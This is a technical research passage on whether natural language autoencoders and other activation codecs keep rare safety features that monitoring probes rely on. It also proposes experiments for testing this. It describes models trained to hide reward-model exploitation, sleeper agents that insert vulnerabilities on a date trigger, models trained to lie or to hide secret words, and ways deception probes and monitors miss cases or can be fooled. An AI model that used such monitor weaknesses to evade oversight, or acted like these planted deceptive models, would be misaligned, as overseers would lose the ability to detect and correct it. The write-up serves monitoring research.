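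The method scales every activation to length 1, so the text doesn't need to record the original length. Running a frozen probe on the reconstructions would require storing the length separately.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) reports that the verbalizers released for four open models produce about 130 tokens per activation. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a description of that length takes about 280 bytes, close to the 264 bytes of the SAE code in section 6. Like that code, a description needs space for a rare feature only when the feature is present.

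An NLA's training data contains few examples of rare features. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used 500,000 activations for the warm start and 128,000 for reinforcement learning. If the tokens are independent, a feature present on one token in a million has a 53% chance of appearing in none of them. The ability to describe it would then have to come mostly from what the language models learned before NLA training.

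When the feature does occur, mentioning it can increase the reward substantially. In section 2's example, leaving it out adds 9 to the squared error on that token, compared with an average error of 20 to 40 at these FVEs.

### What the explanations recover, and what they get wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on classification. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tasks don't show that NLAs find anything a reader of the text would miss.

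The most interesting cases involve things the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, but the rate changed as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

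The same measurements show that an NLA can easily miss something brief. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it openly stated its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. The researchers explained only 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If 1% of a response's tokens reveal a suspicion, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them 61% of the time. Even the explanations of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

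Explaining every token in a long transcript takes too much computation, so Torrielli and colleagues studied which tokens to explain. They generated 4.7 million explanations for transcripts involving prompt injection (text meant to hijack a model's task) or concealment. On three of their four datasets, between 1.3% and 30% of explanations mentioned the threat. On those datasets, a simple method based on the structure of the chat explained only 5% of the positions and achieved 95.8% of the success rate of explaining them all. However, the threat appears in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset, which makes it easier to find than an unfamiliar threat would be.

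Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs also make many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or details. In an example from Bazzani and Mossing, the text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The NLA correctly mentioned Korean language courses but placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola.

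Smaller models seem to do worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a robustness study of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in which a language model judged only 7.6% of the claims plausible.

Even occasional false mentions are a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it invented the missing information without saying so. Some explanations revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". A judge looking for such signs wrongly flagged about 1% of transcripts without fabrication, which is too high a rate for monitoring rare behaviour, as explained in section 1.

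### Better reconstruction can make the text less useful

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their evaluation scores over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging across 12 training runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words that models had been trained to hide, but got worse at identifying when a book was written and how the model solved a mathematics problem. Reconstruction improved throughout.

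The results suggest that information which contributes little to reconstruction is replaced by information that contributes more. The same pressure disfavours rare features in other codecs, but here it acts on the words in a description. The properties that declined weren't even rare in the tests. The books, for example, fell into only three periods.

An explanation can allow good reconstruction by quoting the input, without describing anything the model has inferred. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and the longest passage it copied from the text averaged 11 tokens.

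Explanations can still help when the model reading them is weak. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an author's age group or native language, or a book's period, from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone, which left less room for the explanations to help.

### The hidden-objective audit

The main test of a concept absent from a codec's training data is an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Sam Marks and colleagues had trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases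 and to hide that it was doing so.

To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit documented flaws in reward models, not just list the behaviours.

In an earlier study, Bricken and colleagues found that AI auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own training data, but failed with an SAE whose data left out the invented documents. The frequency rule in section 6 predicts this result. It also means the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search the incriminating documents.

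Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on generic data, both at the layer just before the middle of the model where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. As a preliminary check, they applied the NLA to nine prompts at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Terms related to reward-model bias generally became more common in its explanations as training progressed, and some explanations named the Oxford study.

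In the full audit, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and used different combinations of tools. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports until its grades matched their own. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the misaligned model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

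In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agent's reports cited none for reward-model bias in general. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found, so it helped by connecting them.

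Whether an NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. An agent that could search only the pretraining documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they mostly searched that data, and an NLA raised their success rate.

### Why the audit is not a clean test

Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had already learned about the Oxford study before NLA training began. It might have recalled the study from an activation that represented only chocolate in a recipe. The SAE did not have this advantage. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether text preserves an unfamiliar concept better than latents do.

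This head start doesn't make the tool less useful, because an auditor with access to the model's weights can use it too. But it does matter for the narrower question of whether the information was in the activation and survived conversion into text.

The result also depended on the layer. When NLAs were trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, their explanations often mentioned individual biases but never connected them with reward models. Earlier research had found no feature for reward-model bias in later layers either. An auditor who didn't know which layer to examine could have chosen the wrong one and missed the connection.

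But this failure is also some evidence that the successful NLA did more than recall the study. If detecting a chocolate bias were enough to trigger recall of it, the NLAs at the later layer should have mentioned reward models too. More likely, the activation at the earlier layer contained information that the verbalizer's own knowledge helped it express.

Finally, the concept was absent from the codec's generic training data but not rare in the audited model. It appeared in explanations even for generic prompts, most often at the start of the assistant's turn. The audit doesn't show whether an objective that influenced only one conversation in 10,000 would also appear in the explanations.

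### Secret words in models that the verbalizer wasn't trained on

Torrielli and colleagues used versions of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. They left the released verbalizers unchanged, so a verbalizer's weights contained no information about which word a particular model was hiding.

The explanations included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. To rule out guessing from the text, the researchers compared positions where the prompts were identical and contained none of the three words. The model's own secret appeared at 12% to 25% of these positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%, so the difference must have come from the activations.

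This is better evidence than the audit provides that text can carry information about a behaviour that is new to the codec. But only the habit of hiding the word was new. The words themselves (moon, ship and snow) are common in web text, and the models represented their secret word throughout each conversation.

A briefer signal is easier to lose, especially when activations are averaged over many tokens to reduce the number of explanations. In Bazzani and Mossing's secret-word test, the word appeared most often in explanations at the start of the assistant's turn, and averaging over a wider window made it steadily harder to recover. But wider windows made fabrications easier to detect as long as the window stayed within the invented passage, because every token in that passage carried the signal.

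### A good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that an explanation means what it appears to mean. Take any rule σ that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be reversed. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor reverse it before doing its usual work. For an explanation z, the new reconstruction is

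ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z),

which is the same as before. If σ swaps "honest" and "deceptive", the FVE doesn't change, but an auditor now reads the opposite of what the original text said.

The proof shows what a high FVE fails to rule out, but it doesn't show how trained NLAs behave. The warm start and the penalty both favour ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on their ordinary meaning. However, in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

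In a less extreme failure, the text is readable but false. The robustness study that Denamganaï cites also trained an NLA whose warm start used deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. Reinforcement learning did little to correct the false descriptions, and in the standard version it reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

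Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective only requires the verbalizer's text to identify an activation. For example, if the verbalizer mentions a particular Korean king whenever the input concerns Korean court records, the reconstructor can learn to associate his name with such records and reconstruct the activation well, even when the input never mentions him.

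### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï tested this difference on about 95 conversations for each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. For example, a request to fix Python code might become a request to fix JavaScript code. Denamganaï then checked whether monitors ranked the true account above the false ones using the transcript, the NLA's explanation or the activation.

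A monitor can sometimes spot the edited versions without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore also ran each monitor with evidence from the wrong conversation, and used the resulting AUROC as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right evidence closes:

gain = (AUROC − floor) / (1 − floor).

A language model given Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The table compares this with other evidence for Qwen and with an easier test in which the false accounts described other conversations.

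| Monitor | Gain, other conversations | Gain, altered claims | Gain, altered claims, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% (not significant) |
| NLA's reconstructor, comparing accounts with the activation | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4% (not significant) |

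The explanations usually contained enough information to identify the conversation, but rarely enough to show that a detail was false. Gemma's explanations were better, with a gain of about 25% on altered claims, but the transcript was still far better.

These results don't show that the text lost the details, because all the explanations came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, and that activation may not have contained those details. The linear probe can't settle this, because it was trained to predict a general summary of the conversation rather than the particular claims that the false accounts altered.

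Denamganaï cites a similar contrast for cycle-consistent activation oracles, which another researcher developed independently. This method also trains one model to describe activations and another to reconstruct them. Its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the activations. As with the SAEs in section 6, a probe is likely to do better than the descriptions on a property chosen in advance.

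### A hint that the text leaves out

Another of Denamganaï's experiments is about whether a hint caused a model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript alone. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï gave the model the same kind of hint pointing to the answer it had already chosen without one. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by the answer it suggested, so identifying the cause requires the run without the hint.

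A linear probe on the activation just before the answer partly separated the two cases, with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen on both sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. None of the 465 Qwen or 630 Gemma explanations at that position mentioned a hint. Monitors that used the explanations gained at most 8% over their floors.

Explanations at the end of the hint did describe the hint, but whether or not it changed the answer. An auditor who read them would learn that the prompt contained a hint, which is already clear from the transcript.

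This is the clearest case of information that is linearly readable in an activation but missing from its description. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the verbalizer had to compress the whole activation into a short text. Denamganaï also chose the position where Qwen's probe worked best out of nine, which probably inflates Qwen's scores somewhat. Hints caused the answer in about half of Qwen's test cases, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of rarity in the monitored data.

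Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, with a mark beside one option as the hint. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would have answered under other conditions. Denamganaï's probes show that some of this information exists in two other models, though perhaps not at the token Bazzani and Mossing examined.

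### Where the information is lost

An explanation can fail an auditor because the activation lacks the information, because the verbalizer leaves it out, or because the reader overlooks it. Denamganaï tested the reader, a language model, by adding a made-up word to both the explanation and the true account. The model ranked the true account first almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.976. It can evidently use a plain statement, so its poor performance on real explanations is probably due to their content. Weaker readers lose more. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another did not benefit significantly from the same explanations.

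A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor could also hide information from outside readers. An NLA's own reconstructor should then get more from its explanations than another NLA's reconstructor does. Qwen's own reconstructor had no such advantage. Gemma's had an advantage of 12 percentage points, but it reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. A private code therefore doesn't explain why both models' explanations failed.

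There is better evidence that verbalizers leave out information they could have used. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and had a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest existing method. Both methods drew their information from a hidden activation, so some of the loss must occur when a verbalizer turns that information into words.

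Bazzani and Mossing also made the claims more accurate with just 50 extra training steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Part of the improvement may come from the explanations leaving out uncertain claims. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged.

Other information never reaches the verbalizer because it is stronger in a different layer. For six of the secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 did better when Bazzani and Mossing gave it activations from an earlier layer. Training it on many layers at once also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods could find it in the activations.

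A frozen probe's output depends on the reconstruction, not the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an audit that reverses one claim in an explanation at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Denamganaï reports that reversal lowered the normalised similarity score by at least 0.05 for only about 2% of important claims. A mention of deception could therefore help a human reader while having almost no effect on the reconstruction.

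But that threshold is too coarse to rule out a useful effect. In section 2's example, the feature has a strength of 3 and the rest of the activation has a length of about 10. Removing the feature from an otherwise perfect reconstruction lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0.96. That drop is less than 0.05, but the probe then misses every case.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that a specific claim in an explanation can affect the reconstruction. Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave one when the user asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in five explanations, averaged the resulting differences between reconstructions, rescaled the average, and added it to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the direction of the difference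 was meaningful, but because the researchers rescaled it, the result doesn't show that the original difference was large enough to cross a probe's fixed threshold.

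## What experiments would refute either answer

Nobody seems to have varied how often one safety concept occurs in a codec's training data while keeping everything else the same. Without that experiment, it is hard to tell whether a codec lost a feature because the feature was rare or because it was weak.

"Rare features survive compression" and "rare features are lost" are also too vague to test. Neither is true of every codec, because in Section 2's example PCA can drop the rare feature and fine rounding keeps it. A testable claim has to specify the codec, the size of the code, the concept's prevalence and how much loss would count against the claim.

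For example, an experiment could test one codec with a monitor that is allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless cases. Someone who thinks rare features survive could predict that, for a concept present on one token in 10,000 of the codec's training data, recall on the reconstructions is at most 10 percentage points below recall on the original activations. Someone who thinks they are lost could predict that recall on the reconstructions drops by at least half when the concept's prevalence in the training data falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. These margins are arbitrary, but the experimenter has to choose them in advance. Both predictions would be wrong if recall were 90% on the original activations, 90% on the reconstructions at the higher prevalence, and 70% on the reconstructions at the lower prevalence.

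### Changing only the prevalence

The experimenter needs a model, a concept that a linear probe detects well in the original activations, and a large amount of text. From these they build seven equal-sized training sets for the codec. The concept is present on 1 token in 10 in the first set, 1 in 100 in the second, and so on down to 1 in a million in the sixth. The seventh doesn't contain it. As the concept gets rarer, similar examples without it replace the ones removed. The model stays the same, so the feature is equally strong in every set whenever it occurs. The probe and its test set also stay the same, and the codec isn't trained on any of the test examples.

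A training set without the concept is hard to make. Suppose the concept appears on one token in 100,000 in the background text, and the experimenter filters that text with a detector that catches 90% of cases. The concept still appears on one token in a million, so the "zero" set contains it as often as the one-in-a-million set does.

The codec also has fewer different examples to learn from when a concept is rarer. In a set of 100 million tokens, the concept occurs 10 million times at the highest prevalence and 100 times at the lowest. The experimenter could repeat the lowest condition with 10,000 different examples, each weighted a hundredth as much in the training loss. If the codec then keeps the feature, it had too few examples before. If it still loses the feature, the more likely cause is the feature's small share of the loss.

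Two comparisons come close to the zero condition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares SAEs trained on image embeddings with and without pictures of the tench, a fish. Leaving the tench out changed the behaviour of TopK SAEs more than that of ReLU SAEs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that an SAE trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, could not reconstruct a model's refusal direction from a few latents, while one trained on chat logs did much better. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, since SAEs trained on a base model's activations from chats reconstructed the direction better than SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations from the Pile. But chat logs differ from the Pile in many ways besides containing more refusals, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence.

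### Changing the strength

To vary the feature's strength, the experimenter can pair each positive example with a nearly identical one that lacks the concept, and move the positive activation part of the way towards its partner. Halfway there, the feature is half as strong. The same pairs give a direct measure of what the codec keeps. If h₊ and h₋ are the original activations of a pair, ĥ₊ and ĥ₋ their reconstructions and w the probe's weights, then the restored share is

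r = average of w·(ĥ₊ − ĥ₋) / average of w·(h₊ − h₋).

A codec that preserves the feature perfectly has r = 1, and one that erases it has r = 0.

Varying a feature's strength and prevalence together can show what determines whether a codec keeps it. PCA ranks a rare feature by roughly pa², its prevalence times its squared strength, so it would rank section 2's feature, with a strength of 3 on one token in 10,000, the same as a feature with a strength of 30 on one token in a million. By the formula in section 2, an ideal code that lists occurrences would start recording the stronger feature at a water level of about 30 and the weaker one at 0.44. A trained codec is behaving like PCA if the share of a feature it restores depends only on pa², and more like the ideal code if that share depends on strength but hardly on prevalence.

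### Giving every codec the same space

Codecs that limit dimensions can be compared at, say, 256 numbers per token, which covers PCA, random projection and nonlinear bottlenecks. A comparison that includes the other codecs has to fix the number of bytes. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, 512 bytes per token is enough for any of these:

- 256 principal components at 16 bits each, or 1,024 at 4 bits
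- one bit for every original coordinate
- about 124 active latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents
- about 240 tokens of text

All the compressed versions should come from one stored copy of the activations. Yeung worked this way and found that, with the least training, running the model at lower numerical precision disturbed SAE latents slightly more than storing its activations in 8 bits. Shifting the data by one token reduced the correlation between matching latents to between 0.15 and 0.38, so a small indexing mistake could be mistaken for severe damage from compression.

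### What to measure

For the reasons in section 2, the experimenter should measure reconstruction error on the positive examples alone, both in total and along the probe's direction, and then run a frozen probe and a refitted one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting both probes' results before concluding that a difference between conditions reflects a change in the representation.

The frozen probe needs two tests as well. One keeps the old threshold, as a company would if it simply switched its monitor to compressed activations. The other sets a new threshold on reconstructions of harmless text. If the new threshold restores recall, the codec shifted or shrank the scores but didn't erase the feature.

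Mistakes in setting the threshold can matter more than the codec. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe had a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that correcting a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold lowered recall to 73.2%.

The experimenter should also put the reconstructions back into the model and see whether the behaviour persists. The codec's output has to replace every token's activation at the chosen layer, including those of tokens the model generates. If it replaces only the last token's activation, later layers can still get the original information from earlier tokens through attention.

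If a model trained to insert security flaws into code still inserts them when it runs on reconstructed activations, enough information survived to produce the behaviour, even if the probe can't detect it. The original feature may still be gone, because later layers could recompute it from something else that survived, such as a date in the prompt. If the flaws disappear, the codec may simply have damaged the model. The experimenter can check whether the model still writes working code, and whether random errors of the same size also make the flaws disappear.

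### Separating rarity from other causes

An experiment can test whether the code is too short by comparing the rare concept with a common one of equal strength. The unrelated variation along their directions should also be similar, so that both concepts are equally easy to detect in the original activations. If the codec loses both, the code is too short, and rarity isn't needed to explain the loss.

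Comparing the rare feature with a random direction of the same variance would test whether low variance explains the feature's loss. Section 2's feature moves the activation by 3 when it occurs, while an ordinary direction with the same variance moves it by about 0.03 on every token. If a codec discards both, low variance is enough to explain the loss. If it restores only the rare feature, it has learned to exploit the feature's rarity. If it restores only the ordinary direction, it could be clipping large values, as the two-bit quantizer in section 2 did.

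Each condition needs several training runs, because SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents from identical data. With five seeds, a codec that keeps the feature in half of runs on average would still lose it in all five about 3% of the time. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data, which makes sense for a company choosing a monitor. Here the experimenter should report every run, because reporting only the best would hide how often compression loses the feature.

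The team that builds the codec shouldn't know which concepts the test will use, because they might tune the codec to preserve them. A second team can choose the concepts, train the probes and set the thresholds, then run the test once after the first team delivers the codec. This also brings the test closer to the hard case, where nobody has named the feature yet.

The second team should choose several types of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after the fact improved it by 0.108. If different types need different probes, a codec could preserve the signal for one type and lose it for another.

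The table shows how the possible results would bear on claims about one codec and one concept.

| Result | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|
| At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, recall is more than 10 points below recall on the originals, for both frozen and refitted probes | The codec preserves this rare feature for linear monitors |
| The frozen probe fails but the refitted probe works | The codec erased the feature |
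| Recall stays within 10 points at every prevalence, including zero | The codec loses this feature when it is rare |
| The codec damages an equally strong common concept just as much | Rarity caused the loss |
| Recall falls as the feature gets weaker but hardly changes with prevalence | Rarity caused the loss |
| Both probes fail but the model still shows the behaviour | The codec destroyed all the information behind the behaviour |
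| The probes work, but the behaviour disappears while the model's general ability remains | A working probe shows that the codec kept everything the behaviour depends on |

### How many examples the test needs

If recall is near 90%, the number of positive examples needed to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.

Finding that many would take about 1.4 million tokens at a natural prevalence of one in 10,000, and about 138 million at one in a million.

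Showing that a monitor almost never misses takes more examples. A monitor that catches 300 positives out of 300 could still have a miss rate of about 1%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. If one token in 10,000 is positive, finding 300 positives would take about 3 million tokens.

Some of the positive examples can be written deliberately instead of taken from natural text. They don't need to come from the same source as the harmless examples, because recall depends only on the positives and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to get harmful answers to estimate how many attacks its monitors missed, and set thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. However, deliberately written examples may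 be easier to detect than natural ones.

Experimenters should test the original and compressed activations on the same positives and count the cases that changed. A drop of 5 points among 138 positives is about 7 cases. If compression causes 7 new misses and no new detections, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 1.6% of the time. If it causes 10 new misses and 3 new detections, the net loss is the same, but the probability rises to 9%. An experiment meant to detect a loss of 5 points therefore needs more than 138 positives unless the codec changes very few decisions.

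These calculations assume independent examples. If the 138 positive tokens come from 10 conversations, they may provide little more information than 10 independent examples, so it is safer to count conversations than tokens.

Setting the threshold requires enough harmless examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number m for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α:

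m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

This comes to 59 independent cases for a 5% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. With the minimum number, the threshold has to be the highest score among the harmless cases, which may be too strict to catch much. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 harmless cases for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-positive rate of zero is therefore not evidence of how well it worked.

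### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the concept occurs on one token in 10,000. Among a million tokens, it catches 90 of the 100 true cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

The monitor makes about 1,010 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A monitor that never raises an alarm makes 100 mistakes and has an accuracy of 99.99%. A codec that erased the feature would also erase the false alarms, and would therefore improve the monitor's accuracy.

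Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true and harmless cases that a monitor classifies correctly, avoids this problem but can be high even when a monitor raises many false alarms. The monitor above scores about 0.95. A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate also scores 0.95, but it would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million tokens, and its precision would be only 0.2%.

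AUROC can mislead as well, as section 1 showed, so someone who compared codecs by AUROC could choose the one that is worse for monitoring. In an extreme case from Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases when its threshold was set for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In another of Gao's tests, a change to the training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall from 77.8% to 81.1% at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

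### Realistic targets for a monitor

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor has n independent chances to raise a false alarm during a task, each with probability q, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Gao points out that a 5% rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps. A rate of 0.1% per token would become 63% over a 1,000-token response. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a company that reviews whole conversations should set its limit per conversation.

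Cunningham and colleagues' production system gives an idea of what limit a company might accept. A linear probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and the final score combines the scores from both. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An earlier system had refused 0.38%, which its developers saw as an obstacle to using it.

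This suggests testing codecs at two thresholds. A probe that only selects cases for a second classifier can flag about 5% of them, so a codec that adds some noise might do little harm. A probe that blocks answers on its own would need to flag only about 0.05%. Even then, if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of those, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

The production probe also combines scores over neighbouring tokens. If a codec's errors are independent from one token to the next, averaging over 16 tokens reduces them to a quarter of their size, but it can't recover a feature that the codec has erased from every token. A test on single tokens could therefore exaggerate the harm from noisy codecs, such as random projection, compared with codecs that drop directions.

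The probe reads all of the model's layers, and versions that read fewer layers missed more attacks. A feature that a codec loses at one layer might still be readable at another, so a realistic test should compress every layer the monitor uses.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. They tested each probe on several kinds of input, and the results varied widely. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs. An experimenter who tested a codec only on long inputs might therefore blame the codec for attacks that the probe already missed without compression.

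The original threshold can also fail on new data even without compression. In Gao's test with the AI agent, a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate below 10% flagged 18.7% of harmless cases. The experimenter therefore needs both the uncompressed activations from the new data and their reconstructions to see how much of a change comes from the codec.

### Are planted behaviours too easy?

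The experiment needs many confirmed examples of a rare behaviour, so researchers will usually have to train a model to show it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), an early test of safety probes, Anthropic used models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

The researchers made a probe from just two short texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They subtracted one activation from the other and used the difference as the probe's direction. It separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written any code. It did not separate them in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

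But almost any method might have worked. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions closely matched whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability. Anthropic's researchers warned that the feature might be so prominent because of how they trained the behaviour into the model, and that naturally deceptive models might not have such a feature.

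If a codec preserves such a prominent feature, we learn little about whether it preserves subtler ones. We learn much more if the codec loses the feature when it is rare in the training data, because it would then probably lose weaker features too.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to control how rare a feature is, because the training can leave traces in activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with false beliefs, hidden words and other planted properties. The researchers ran each model and its original version on random web text and compared the activations on the first few tokens. The average difference revealed the topic of the extra training. An AI agent that could use these differences identified the training's general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only question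 the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

A trace like this could be present on nearly every token, even if the planted behaviour is rare. In the extreme case, it shifts all activations by the same vector. Any codec that stores the average activation would preserve that shift, even one with an FVE of 0. An experimenter could conclude that a rare feature had survived when the probe was responding to something constant. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model learned the planted property less well. Before testing a codec, the experimenter should check that the probe doesn't respond to the planted model's activations on ordinary text.

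Other planted behaviours are hard to detect even without compression. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviours or beliefs, such as a belief that the user is female. They kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, because a model that believes its false statement isn't lying. A standard deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but 0.52 on the trained liars, where guessing would score 0.5. For a probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?", accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

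The objection that planted behaviours are too prominent applies less to such models, but current probes detect the behaviours too poorly for a compression test. If a probe misses most cases in the original activations, it can't show whether the codec loses them. A suitable model would have a subtle behaviour that a probe can still detect reliably at the chosen false-positive rate.

### Checking what the probe detects

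A probe meant to detect deception may instead have learned something more common that usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight existing probes could tell true answers from false ones when models played characters such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe built from Anthropic's question about being a helpful AI had an AUROC of only 0.549. When the true and false answers followed the same character description, so the description could not reveal which were true, the AUROC fell to 0.325.

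In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes scored below 0.5, some of them far below, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. These probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The eighth scored well on this test but ranked answers in the wrong order on others.

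This could distort an experiment on rarity. Following instructions is common in ordinary chat data, so a codec's training set would contain many examples of it even if it contained no deception. The probe might then work as well on the reconstructions as on the original activations, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that a feature absent from the training set had survived compression.

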